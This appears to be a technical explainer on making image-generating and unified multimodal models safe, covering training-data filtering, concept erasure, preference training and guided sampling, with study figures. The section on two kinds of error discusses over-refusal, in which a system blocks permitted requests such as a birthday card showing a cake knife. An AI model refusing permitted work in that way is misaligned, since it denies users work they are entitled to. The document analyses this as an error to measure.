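# Safety alignment of image generation models: refusal training, output filtering and the safety of the whole system

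## What is a unified multimodal model, and where can unsafe images be stopped?

A unified multimodal model is a single model that can both interpret and generate text and images. In one conversation, a user can ask it what a photograph shows, ask it to draw something, or give it a picture and ask for a changed version. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a unified model as one that supports at least one understanding task, such as answering questions about a photograph, and at least one generation task, such as drawing from a description. This definition excludes text-to-image models, which only turn written prompts into images, and chat models that can look at pictures but answer only in words.

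Before March 2025, ChatGPT sent image requests to DALL·E 3, a separate text-to-image model. That month, OpenAI moved image generation into GPT-4o, the model users were already chatting with. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers the new feature's risks and tests, describes image generation as "embedded natively" in the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people were making 4 billion images a week with the company's tools by November 2026.

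### How a model produces an image

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. During training, a program mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and a neural network learns to reverse the mixing. In rectified flow, the variant that Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, chose for their model BAGEL, the mixture lies on a straight line between image and noise:

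$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the caption, and learns to predict the direction $\epsilon - x_0$ by minimizing the squared error. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, computes the direction, takes a small step the other way, and repeats. All parts of the image sharpen together, with the broad layout appearing before the fine detail. Most of these models work on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder turns the result back into pixels.

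The prompt acts through a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the program computes one direction with the prompt ($v_c$) and one without it ($v_\varnothing$), then exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$ greater than 1:

$$v = v_\varnothing + w\,(v_c - v_\varnothing).$$

An autoregressive model produces a picture much as a language model produces a sentence, one token after another. A tokenizer first cuts the image into patches and replaces each patch with the number of the closest entry in a fixed codebook. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Janus-Pro*, use a codebook of 16,384 entries and shrink each side of the image by a factor of 16, so a picture of 384 by 384 pixels becomes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 tokens. The model predicts the first token from the prompt $c$, the second from the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end:

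$$p(x_1,\dots,x_{576}\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{576} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\,c).$$

Generating an image in sequence is slow. *Lumina-DiMOO* (Xin, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that early autoregressive models often needed several minutes per image, and Deng and colleagues rate the images from such models below those from diffusion models. Both groups were presenting rival designs, though, and the largest deployment switched from diffusion to autoregressive generation. OpenAI (2025) describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive.

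### Autoregressive, diffusion and hybrid designs

Autoregressive unified models put text and image tokens into one sequence. Chameleon, which Meta published in 2024, does this with a single network and no special decoder for either text or images. Janus-Pro also uses a single network but has two image encoders. One extracts meaning from images the model takes as input, and the other supplies the codebook numbers for images it generates. Chen and colleagues separated the encoders because understanding and generating images require different information.

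Lumina-DiMOO generates both text and images by diffusion. Adding Gaussian noise to a word makes little sense, so the model uses masked tokens as noise instead. It starts from a fully masked sequence, predicts all the tokens at once, keeps the most probable predictions, masks the rest again and repeats. Xin and colleagues added 8,192 image tokens to a vocabulary of 126,345 text tokens, and report that the model generates images 32 times faster than a comparable autoregressive model.

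Hybrids write text token by token and generate images by diffusion. BAGEL does both inside one transformer, the standard network architecture behind language models. It has two full sets of weights, one for text and the images the model reads, the other for the image it is generating, and the two exchange information at every layer. A looser kind of hybrid connects a language backbone (the language model on which a unified model is built) to a separate diffusion model, which generates the image from the backbone's internal representation of the request. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) puts Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 in this group. This looser design takes less compute to train, but Deng and colleagues warn that compressing a long conversation into a small number of signals can lose much of its content.

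The labels are not settled. *DiFuse* (2026) lists BAGEL as a hybrid, while *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) lists it as a diffusion model. How much the reading and drawing sides share probably matters more for safety, and they can share less than the word "unified" suggests. When Deng and colleagues compared designs on a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters, separate weights for drawing worked better than fully shared ones, most clearly on image generation. They suggest that the objectives for reading and drawing pull a network's weights toward different values.

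Training one ability does not reliably improve related ones either. In *Beyond Structural Unification*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which further training of BAGEL raised its score on one test of image understanding from 0.519 to 0.526 but lowered its score on another from 65.9 to 61.2. They do not blame shared weights alone, because the models they compare also differ in data and starting point.

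### What users ask for and what policies forbid

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, a set of safety tests for unified models, separate four tasks that end in an image:

- Text-to-image: a prompt goes in and an image comes out.
- Editing: the user supplies an image and an instruction to change it.
- Composition: the user supplies two images and an instruction for combining them, such as putting this dog on that sofa.
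- Multi-turn editing: the user asks for an image and then revises it. In UniSAFE this takes four turns, the first of them an ordinary text-to-image request.

Few open models offer all four. In the released code that Lee and colleagues tested, Janus-Pro generates images only from text, while BAGEL also supports editing but not composition.

Their list of harms for image output has seven categories, each with forbidden and permitted cases.

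| Category | Forbidden, for example | Permitted, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Brandished weapons, gore, self-harm | Medical images in a neutral setting |
| Sexual content | Explicit nudity, sexual violence | Non-erotic nudity in art or medicine |
| Hate | Dehumanising images of a protected group | Records of an incident that reject the prejudice |
| Illicit and dangerous content | Glamorised crime, visual instructions for it | News reporting, fiction that does not endorse the act |
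| Forgery and manipulation | Fake passports, invented arrests of politicians | Plainly labelled fiction or teaching material |
| Legal rights | A person's face in an advertisement without consent | Brand images in news or commentary |
| Disturbing content | Body horror meant to shock, cruelty to animals | Horror in fiction, with a warning |

Other lists use different categories. OpenAI counts extremism, self-harm and political images separately, and Peng and colleagues have headings for biased opinion and privacy leakage. The right-hand column causes most of the practical trouble. Nudity, blood and passports all appear in both allowed and prohibited images, so a filter that detects only the subject of a picture cannot apply the policy.

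### A birthday card, from prompt to screen

Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of her father cutting a cake with a knife and asks for a card with balloons for his seventieth birthday. The request is harmless, but it still goes through every point where a developer can act against harmful ones.

The earliest point is the **training data**, which the developer chose before she typed anything. Developers remove a kind of image at this stage to keep the model from learning to draw it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, mentions classifiers that screen out material such as sexual content involving minors. A crude filter has side effects. If it discarded every picture of a blade, for example, the model could end up bad at drawing cake knives.

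The next place to stop unsafe images is the **weights**, the numbers a model learns in training. A developer can alter them after training, for instance by concept erasure, which changes the generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept.

The model may answer the request with a **refusal**, usually in words. It has to refuse before it starts drawing. Once Lumina-DiMOO begins an image, its sampling program restricts every choice to the 8,192 image tokens, so the model can no longer produce a sentence such as "I can't help with that". For the birthday card, the model goes ahead, perhaps after rewriting the request. BAGEL can write a fuller prompt first, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can bring in live web search. The text that guides the drawing may therefore differ from what the woman typed.

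An **input filter** is a separate classifier that checks the prompt and any uploaded images before generation. It needs to check them together, because an innocent photograph and an innocent-sounding instruction can combine to produce a harmful edit. If the filter rejects the request, the result is a system block. Lee and colleagues classify a response as a model refusal if it declines the request in words, and as a system block if the system returns an error message or nothing.

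Safety measures can also act during the **generation process**. The guidance formula that pulls a diffusion model toward a prompt can push each step away from a description of nudity or gore if its sign is reversed. Inspecting a partly generated image is harder because the image is mostly noise in the early steps.

When the card is finished, an **output classifier** checks it before the woman sees it. Some operators use a safety reasoning model for this, which is a multimodal model trained to reason about a written policy and the content it is given. OpenAI uses one to check both inputs and outputs.

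After the card appears on her screen, the last remaining point is **account monitoring**, which looks for patterns across many requests that no check on a single image can find. OpenAI describes this for biological misuse, where automated systems and human reviewers look for repeated attempts and the company suspends some accounts. Monitoring can't stop an image that has already been shown, but it can prevent later ones.

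Data filtering, weight changes and refusal training shape the model itself, so every copy keeps their effects. The filters and the monitoring run outside the model, on the operator's computers.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose the output classifier mistakes the cake knife for a brandished weapon and withholds the card. This is over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a request that the policy allows. The opposite error is showing the user an unsafe image, which OpenAI's system card labels "unsafe generation presented". An unsafe image that the model generates but the output classifier stops does not count as this error, because system-level safety concerns what reaches the user.

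Researchers measure the two errors on different sets of requests. The attack success rate is the share of test requests designed to elicit harmful content that succeed. The over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the system refuses. For any one classifier, a stricter threshold lowers the attack success rate but raises the over-refusal rate. On a large service, even a low rate can mean many errors. If a service that generates 4 billion images a week wrongly withheld one in a thousand (an invented rate), it would withhold 4 million acceptable images a week.

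A test that counts only unsafe outputs gives its best score to a system that refuses everything. Peng and colleagues guard against this by also running standard tests of general ability, but their benchmark doesn't measure false alarms on harmless but sensitive requests. The general tests would expose a model that refuses indiscriminately, but would be unlikely to reveal one that refuses harmless requests involving knives.

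Whether an image is unsafe sometimes depends on the request as well as the picture. Peng and colleagues distinguish intrinsic safety, which is judged from the output alone, from contextual safety, which is judged from the output and the request together. A gory picture is intrinsically unsafe whatever the user wanted. A plain portrait of a neighbour is intrinsically safe, but it is contextually unsafe if the user asked for it to illustrate a made-up arrest.

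### Why safety was tuned one task at a time

Per-task tuning, meaning safety training or filtering designed for one kind of input and output, was sensible while each model did one job, because developers knew what could go in and come out and could build safeguards around that. A text-to-image model produces only images, so it cannot refuse in words. Its developers could filter the training images, alter the generator, and check both the prompt and the picture. A chat model produced only text, so its developers could train it on examples of harmful requests followed by polite refusals.

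Safety tests were divided the same way. Lee and colleagues compared six earlier benchmarks and found that none covered composition. One covered text-to-image requests, one image editing, and one multi-turn editing, while the other three covered only text output.

A unified model usually begins as a language model, which may already have had refusal training, and is then trained to generate images. Its developers can extend the safety training as they go. According to Lee and colleagues, Chameleon's fine-tuning included safety examples, and its developers tested it on 20,000 crowd-sourced prompts and in 445 sessions with testers trying to provoke harmful output. Safeguards carried over from a single-task model check less of the context. A prompt filter built for text-to-image generation is designed for one sentence that describes the whole picture, but by the fourth turn of an edit, the prompt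 may be "make it bigger", where "it" can be identified only from the image.

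## Does removing unsafe images from the training data make a generator safe?

Developers filter training data in three steps: they score every image, choose a threshold, and drop whatever scores above it. The score $s(x)$ comes from a classifier that estimates how likely image $x$ is to be unsafe. Developers who run several classifiers often drop an image if any one of them flags it:

$$\text{drop } x \quad \text{if} \quad s_k(x) > \tau_k \ \text{ for at least one classifier } k.$$

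In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used this rule to build an open dataset of 104 million captioned images. Safety filtering started with 121.1 million images. An earlier safety review of one source had already rejected 1.29 million of these, and three detectors of sexual content removed another 1.19 million. To check for unsafe images that the filtering had missed, the team inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known unsafe images in the remaining data and found nothing harmful.

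Removing every image that any detector flags lets fewer unsafe images through, but it also removes more harmless ones. Just above one detector's threshold, Aubin and colleagues found mostly mild or harmless pictures, typically nudes in sculpture and painting. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual collection of web documents, reports a manual check of a similar filter. Only 63.4% of 1,000 removed images were unsafe, and none of 1,000 kept images were. Finding no unsafe images in a sample of 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, which would mean some 300,000 unsafe images in a collection the size of MONET.

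### Why reading the captions is not enough

A filter that checks only captions takes little compute, but it works only if the captions describe what the images show, and web captions often don't. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web, gives the example of a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". One of MONET's sources has 9.6 million images and no captions.

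The DataComp team classed 1.0% of a sample of captions as sexually explicit, while Google's image detector classed 3.5% of a sample of images as adult. The samples and thresholds differ, so the comparison is rough. On these figures, a caption filter would miss more than two-thirds of adult images, even if every caption it flagged belonged to one. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) estimates that 130 million pairs from websites categorised as adult remained in the pool after both captions and images were filtered, though not everything on such a site is explicit.

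*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), an audit of the LAION web datasets, found a correlation of only about 0.23 between an image's unsafe score and the hatefulness of its caption. The correlation is low partly because the image classifier mainly detects sexual content, while the text classifier detects hate. But the audit also found inoffensive images with captions describing sexual violence against women, and an image filter would keep these pairs.

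### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2

OpenAI trained its own classifiers to filter graphic violence and sexual content out of the training data for DALL·E 2, released in 2022. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, reasoning that teaching the model more later would be much easier than making it forget. The filters discarded about 5% of the data, and most of those images broke no rule.

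OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic material when prompted for it. It also produced almost only images of men for the prompt "a ceo". The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%.

To correct this, OpenAI gave extra weight to the kinds of image that the filters had made rarer. Another classifier estimated the probability $P$ that an image came from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one, and training counted that image $P/(1-P)$ times, so an image with $P = 0.8$ counted four times. This reduced the changes for both words to about 1%. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company later made its filters less selective, partly to reduce bias against images of women.

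Stability AI had similar trouble with Stable Diffusion 2. It filtered the training data with LAION's classifier, which scores images from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) and has a recommended threshold of 0.5. Stability AI used a threshold of 0.1, according to its model card, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to generate people. Within weeks it released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a threshold of 0.98.

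### Training one model on cleaner and dirtier data

OpenAI's comparison showed the direction of the effect but did not quantify it. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) quantified it by training the same text-to-image model repeatedly on datasets that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe images. Felix Friedrich, the first author, works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models and supplied computing resources for the study. FLUX models also generated most of the training images.

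The team began with 7.94 million synthetic images. LlavaGuard, a classifier built on a vision-language model, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. Removing these gave the 0% dataset, and duplicating them gave datasets with 5% and 9.6% unsafe images. The smaller datasets were random subsets, except for one of a million images that contained all 96,000 unsafe ones. Every model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained for 100,000 steps.

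Each model then generated 1,000 images from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which aim to elicit unsafe images. A substantial part of the prompts came from sites such as Civitai, so they reflect what some people ask for. Four classifiers judged the images, and the percentages below come from one of them, LlavaGuard.

| Training images | Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Safe prompts |
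|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |

Models trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe output, but only when given adversarial prompts. With safe prompts, the rate of unsafe output stayed near 1% for every model, which Friedrich and colleagues attributed to classifier noise. An ordinary user would therefore not notice whether the developer had filtered the data.

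The effect also levels off. With $p$ as the unsafe percentage of the training data, the team fitted this curve for the percentage of unsafe outputs:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}.$$

Half of the possible increase in unsafe output has already occurred when 1.2% of the training images are unsafe, which is the level in the unmodified data. Partly cleaning a dataset with many unsafe images therefore reduces unsafe output only slightly. Cutting the share of unsafe images from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by 0.9 points, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered unsafe output by about 4 points.

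The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. Mixing the same 96,000 unsafe images into 7.9 million images led to 20.6% unsafe output, while mixing them into one million led to 26.2%. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so models trained on a higher share also saw unsafe images more often. To separate the effect of share from that of repeated exposure, the team trained a model on data with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe output rose only slightly, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

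Filtering worked best on harms that depend on how something looks. The amount of sexual content and nudity in the outputs followed the training data most closely, whereas hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for little of the increase in unsafe outputs, so the number of images in a category is a poor guide to which categories to remove first.

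### What could cause the remaining 16.6%

The model trained without any flagged images still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time, which Friedrich and colleagues call the floor. When the team ran 256 prompts 16 times each, 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe image, 2% always did, and about 40% sometimes did, so the floor does not come from a fixed list of bad prompts.

One possible cause is unsafe images that the filter missed. Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the dataset using only images that all four classifiers rated safe, which discarded another 14.7%. The floor fell only to 13.6%, and even that drop is uncertain, because retraining the ordinary 0% model with five different random seeds gave averages from 14.5% to 19.3%. They argue that missed images cannot explain the floor, since a majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the original 0% dataset. But in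 their own results, 1.2% of unsafe data added 4 points, so 1.0% could add nearly as much. It could not add 16 points, though, and most of the floor remained under the stricter filter. Missed images therefore probably explain a small part of the floor, unless all four classifiers miss many of the same unsafe images.

Synthetic training data does not explain the floor either. It rose to 23.1% when the team trained on 1.5 million real images from MONET, after removing those that LlavaGuard flagged. Dataset size probably did not cause the increase, because a synthetic set half as large gave a floor of 15.3%. Real photographs may show a wider range of bodies, injuries and weapons than the output of commercial image models, but the team did not test this.

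The **text encoder** is another candidate. This separate network turns the prompt into vectors, and the generator draws from those vectors. Developers often take an encoder ready-made and freeze it, so cleaning the images does not change what it has learned about unsafe words. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, retrained CLIP, a widely used pair of text and image encoders, to ignore unsafe content. Let $t^*$ be an unsafe sentence, $c(t^*)$ the same sentence without its unsafe part, $T_0$ the original text encoder and $T$ the retrained one. The goal is

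$$T(t^*) \approx T_0(c(t^*)).$$

The encoder was trained on 165,000 sets of four items: a safe image, its caption, and an unsafe version of each. Part of the training objective moves the vectors of unsafe items toward those of their safe counterparts, and the rest keeps the vectors of safe items where they were. Given an unsafe prompt, a generator connected to this encoder receives roughly the vectors for the safe version and draws that version.

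Friedrich and colleagues trained their model on the 0% data with each of three encoders. The floor was 16.6% with the default encoder, T5-Gemma, 14.7% with ordinary CLIP and 9.6% with Safe-CLIP. They report that Safe-CLIP reduced the floor by 42%, but that is relative to T5-Gemma. The reduction is about a third relative to ordinary CLIP, which is the fairer comparison. Changing the encoder still helped more than filtering did, since Safe-CLIP with unfiltered data gave 13.0% and ordinary CLIP with filtered data gave 14.7%.

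This kind of encoder has drawbacks. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, report that Safe-CLIP's accuracy at classifying images without task-specific training fell by about 22%. They blame poorly matched training pairs. In one pair, the unsafe caption described a gun beside a child and the safe caption described a cake. Matching each unsafe item to the closest safe one recovered up to 8%. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead trains the encoder to recognise unsafe content rather than forget it. Friedrich and colleagues found that image quality was nearly the same with CLIP and Safe-CLIP, but *SafeText* (2025) found that an earlier method of aligning the encoder significantly changed the images for safe prompts. Some unified models have no separate text encoder to replace.

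Friedrich and colleagues suspect that models can produce unsafe images by recombining harmless concepts. A model trained on separate, innocent pictures of people, kitchen knives and red paint may be able to combine them into a violent one. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the Stable Diffusion 2 filter on similar grounds. He told users that the company had to block either images of children or pornography, because allowing both was too dangerous (Fortune, 2022).

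Recombination is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The team inferred it by ruling out other explanations. One was a single "unsafe direction" in the encoder's vectors, but removing that direction did not lower the floor. Safe-CLIP's success also fits recombination, since a generator that never receives the unsafe part of a request is not prompted to assemble it. A direct test would be to remove one harmless ingredient from the training data and check whether the harmful combination disappears.

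Finally, classifier error may account for some of the unsafe images counted against the model trained on 0% unsafe data. The four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of that model's images. LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% after 25,000 training steps and 15.6% after 100,000. The training data was equally clean throughout, so malformed pictures may have triggered many of the early flags. Older detectors also struggled with generated images: in a hand-labelled sample from *DiffusionDB* (2022), only 31.5% of the images that one detector flagged were really unsafe. The low rate on safe prompts does not rule out classifier error, because adversarial prompts produce many more borderline pictures. All four classifiers did rate the model trained on 0% as safer than those trained on 1.2% and 5%, so it is more certain that filtering helps than how many unsafe images remain after it.

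### What filtering costs and what it protects

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality from filtering. The FID score, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), was 28.1 with filtering and 27.9 without. But their filter removed only 1.2% of the images, and an average over everyday scenes can hide the loss of one kind of subject. In DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, the damage mainly affected the generation of people, especially women. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) describes an extreme case in which developers removed all people from the training data and then could not get the model to draw a person.

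Changing the filtering policy is also slow, because the developer has to score the images and train the model again. Scoring the 7.94 million images with LlavaGuard took about 370 GPU-hours, roughly three times as many as the average training run in the main study. A filter that removes nudity also removes examples the model would need to generate permitted medical illustrations.

An advantage of removing unsafe images from the training data is that someone who obtains a copy of the model cannot switch on a concept it never learned. They would have to train the model on that concept, whereas concept erasure starts with a model that has already learned it.

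Later training can undo much of the benefit of filtering, even unintentionally. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers rated safe. Unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on 0% unsafe data, and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the one trained on 1.2%. The gap between the two models shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.3. The researchers suggest that the measured rates rose because fine-tuning made the models more capable and their images more realistic.

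## How can a trained generator be changed so that it avoids unsafe images?

Even after Friedrich and colleagues removed every flagged training image, their model generated unsafe images for 18.3% of adversarial prompts. A developer who wants a lower rate, or who starts from someone else's model, has to change the generator or the way it samples. Concept erasure and preference training change the weights once, before release. Guidance and learned intervention correct each image during sampling without changing the weights. Researchers developed all four approaches around diffusion models, and autoregressive generators have needed separate methods.

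Many of the studies use the same test, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). Its 4,703 prompts cover seven categories of harm, and many of them lead to unsafe images without asking for anything explicit.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

The best-known early method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs the name of a concept, such as "nudity", and no images. Early versions of Stable Diffusion predict the noise in a partly noised image, and guidance works on those predictions just as it works on directions. Let $\theta$ be the weights under training and $\theta^*$ those of a frozen copy of the original model. For a given noisy image, the frozen copy predicts the noise $\epsilon^*_c$ with the text $c$ that names the concept, and $\epsilon^*_\varnothing$ without any text. ESD trains $\theta$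 until the edited model's own prediction for $c$ matches this target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon^*_c - \epsilon^*_\varnothing).$$

The term in brackets is the concept's direction, which is how the prediction changes when the concept is in the prompt. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this direction. ESD subtracts $\eta$ times the direction and trains the weights so that the model predicts the result. For example, if the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for one number in the image without text and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity", then with $\eta = 1$ the new target is $0.2 - (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$.

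The formula comes from a goal about probabilities:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows the concept. With $\eta=1$, an image that very probably shows nudity (0.9) becomes nine times less likely relative to one that probably doesn't (0.1).

In each training step, the model being edited partly denoises an image of the concept. The frozen copy then predicts the noise twice, with and without the concept's name, and one gradient update moves the edited model toward a target that combines the two predictions. The edit takes 1,000 of these steps, each on a single image. By comparison, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to Gandikota and colleagues.

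Which weights the developer trains determines when a concept is erased. Training only the cross-attention layers, through which text enters the image network, erases a concept when the prompt names it. Removing Van Gogh's style this way left other painters' styles almost unchanged. Training the remaining layers instead removes the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. Erasing nudity requires this second approach because nudity can appear in images even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

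On the I2P prompts, NudeNet, a nudity detector, found 796 exposed body parts in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 134 after erasure with $\eta=1$. It found 417 in the output of Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. Raising $\eta$ removed a little more nudity but did much more damage to images of ordinary subjects, which the team measured by how well a classifier recognised ten kinds of object in generated pictures.

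| Erasure strength $\eta$ | Nudity erased | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Erasing objects had the same side effect. On average, the classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on the nine other classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn had the worst effect, cutting accuracy on the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" mostly removed the crosses and left the buildings. A concept evidently has no sharp boundary in a network's weights, and a broad harm such as hate may be harder to capture with one name than a French horn is.

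ESD works less well on newer models. Han, Gong and colleagues (2025) applied it to FLUX.1 in *VCE*, and the count of nude body parts fell only from 605 to 506. EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for that kind of model, reduced the count to 199. More recently, *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as a reward optimization problem for flow-matching models, the family that includes rectified flow.

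### Training on pairs of safe and unsafe images

Erasure also works poorly on long lists of concepts. In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to erase 723 harmful concepts at once with ESD and with a later editing method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), and both models collapsed. Their own method, first released as SafetyDPO, instead trains the generator on pairs of images.

A language model and the image generator make the training pairs automatically. The language model writes a prompt containing a harmful concept, such as a homicide, and then rewrites it without the harm while changing as little else as possible. The generator draws an image from each version, which gives an unsafe prompt $p^U$ with its image $x^U$ and a safe prompt $p^S$ with its image $x^S$. No human labels the images, so some labels are wrong. Detectors flagged only 51% of the images that the unmodified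 Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew from the test prompts, so many of the "unsafe" training images were probably harmless.

Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique that developers first used to fit language models to people's choices between two answers. For a diffusion model, define

$$g(x,p) = \ell_\theta(x,p) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x,p).$$

Here $\ell_\theta(x,p)$ is the trained model's error when it predicts the noise added to image $x$ given prompt $p$, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the same error for a frozen copy. A negative $g$ means that training has made the model better at producing $x$ from $p$. With $x^+$ as the preferred image and $x^-$ as the rejected one, the loss is

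$$L(x^+,x^-,p) = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,g(x^+,p)-g(x^-,p)\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The loss falls as the model gets better at the preferred image and worse at the rejected one. Liu and colleagues add two copies of it:

$$L(x^S,x^U,p^U) + L(x^S,x^U,p^S).$$

The first term teaches the model to answer an unsafe prompt with the safe picture. Used alone, it rewards the model for ignoring what users ask, so the second term teaches the model to answer the safe prompt with the same picture. Without the second term, the share of images that were flagged rose from 7% to 16%, and the pictures matched ordinary captions less well.

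The team trained seven "experts", one for each category of harm, because a single set of updates was poor at learning what to allow and what to avoid in every category at once. For example, the model should still produce a kitchen with knives, but not someone threatening another person with a knife. Each expert is a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the frozen model. To merge them, the team ran 100 unsafe prompts through every expert, noted which expert responded most strongly at each neuron, and kept that expert's weights there. With the merged LoRA, between 4% and 9% of images were still flagged, depending on the category, compared with between 16% and 22% for a single LoRA trained on all the categories.

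On the I2P prompts, which were not used in training, preference training cut the share of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images flagged as unsafe from 36% to 11%, while ESD cut it to 25% and UCE to 30%. For the larger SDXL, preference training cut the share from 31% to 8%. The comparison with ESD and UCE somewhat favours preference training, because it used the full set of prompts and images while they were given only the seven category names.

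Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Liu and colleagues report that more training data helped, but the share flagged was 10% with a tenth of the data, 16% with a quarter, 17% with half and 7% with all of it. Since training on a tenth of the data did better than training on half, chance differences between runs may amount to several percentage points.

*SafeCtrl* (2025) raises another objection, that updating the whole model can also alter safe parts of a picture. It instead trains a separate module on the same kind of preference pairs. The module marks the unsafe region while the image is forming and changes only that region.

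### Steering each sampling step

Safe Latent Diffusion, from 2022, leaves the weights as they are. At each step the program makes a third prediction, $\epsilon_u$, from a text that describes unsafe content, in addition to the prediction $\epsilon_c$ with the user's prompt and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ without one. In simplified form, it then computes

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing) - s\,(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing),$$

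where $w$ is the usual guidance factor and $s$ the strength of the push away from unsafe content. This is the subtraction that ESD trains into the weights, carried out afresh for every image. Nothing needs training, but three predictions per step take about half as much computation again as two.

Results depend heavily on $s$. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method at its four preset strengths on 931 I2P prompts related to nudity. From the weakest setting to the strongest, it removed 12.1%, 44.7%, 71.1% and 82.6% of detected nudity. ESD removed 63.9% in the same test, so guidance removed more than erasure only at the two strongest settings. The strongest setting also reduces image quality the most. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026), it worsened FID from 14.4 to 18.8.

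A single text description of "unsafe content" gives only one direction to steer away from, but nudity or violence can take many visual forms. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the description with a set of prototypes, each summarising one typical form of the concept, and steers generation away from them.

### Learning when to intervene

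Han and Lee criticize Safe Latent Diffusion because its push is fixed in advance, regardless of how the image is developing. They keep the generator frozen and use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach a small second network, called the policy, how hard to push at each stage.

**Estimating the finished picture.** Halfway through sampling, the image is still too noisy for an ordinary classifier. But the generator has just predicted the noise, so the program can subtract it. Let $z_t$ be the compressed noisy image at step $t$, $\hat\epsilon$ the predicted noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ a known number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise increases. The estimate of the clean image is

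$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

In rectified flow this becomes simpler. The network predicts the direction $v$, and $x_t - t\,v$ gives an estimate of $x_0$.

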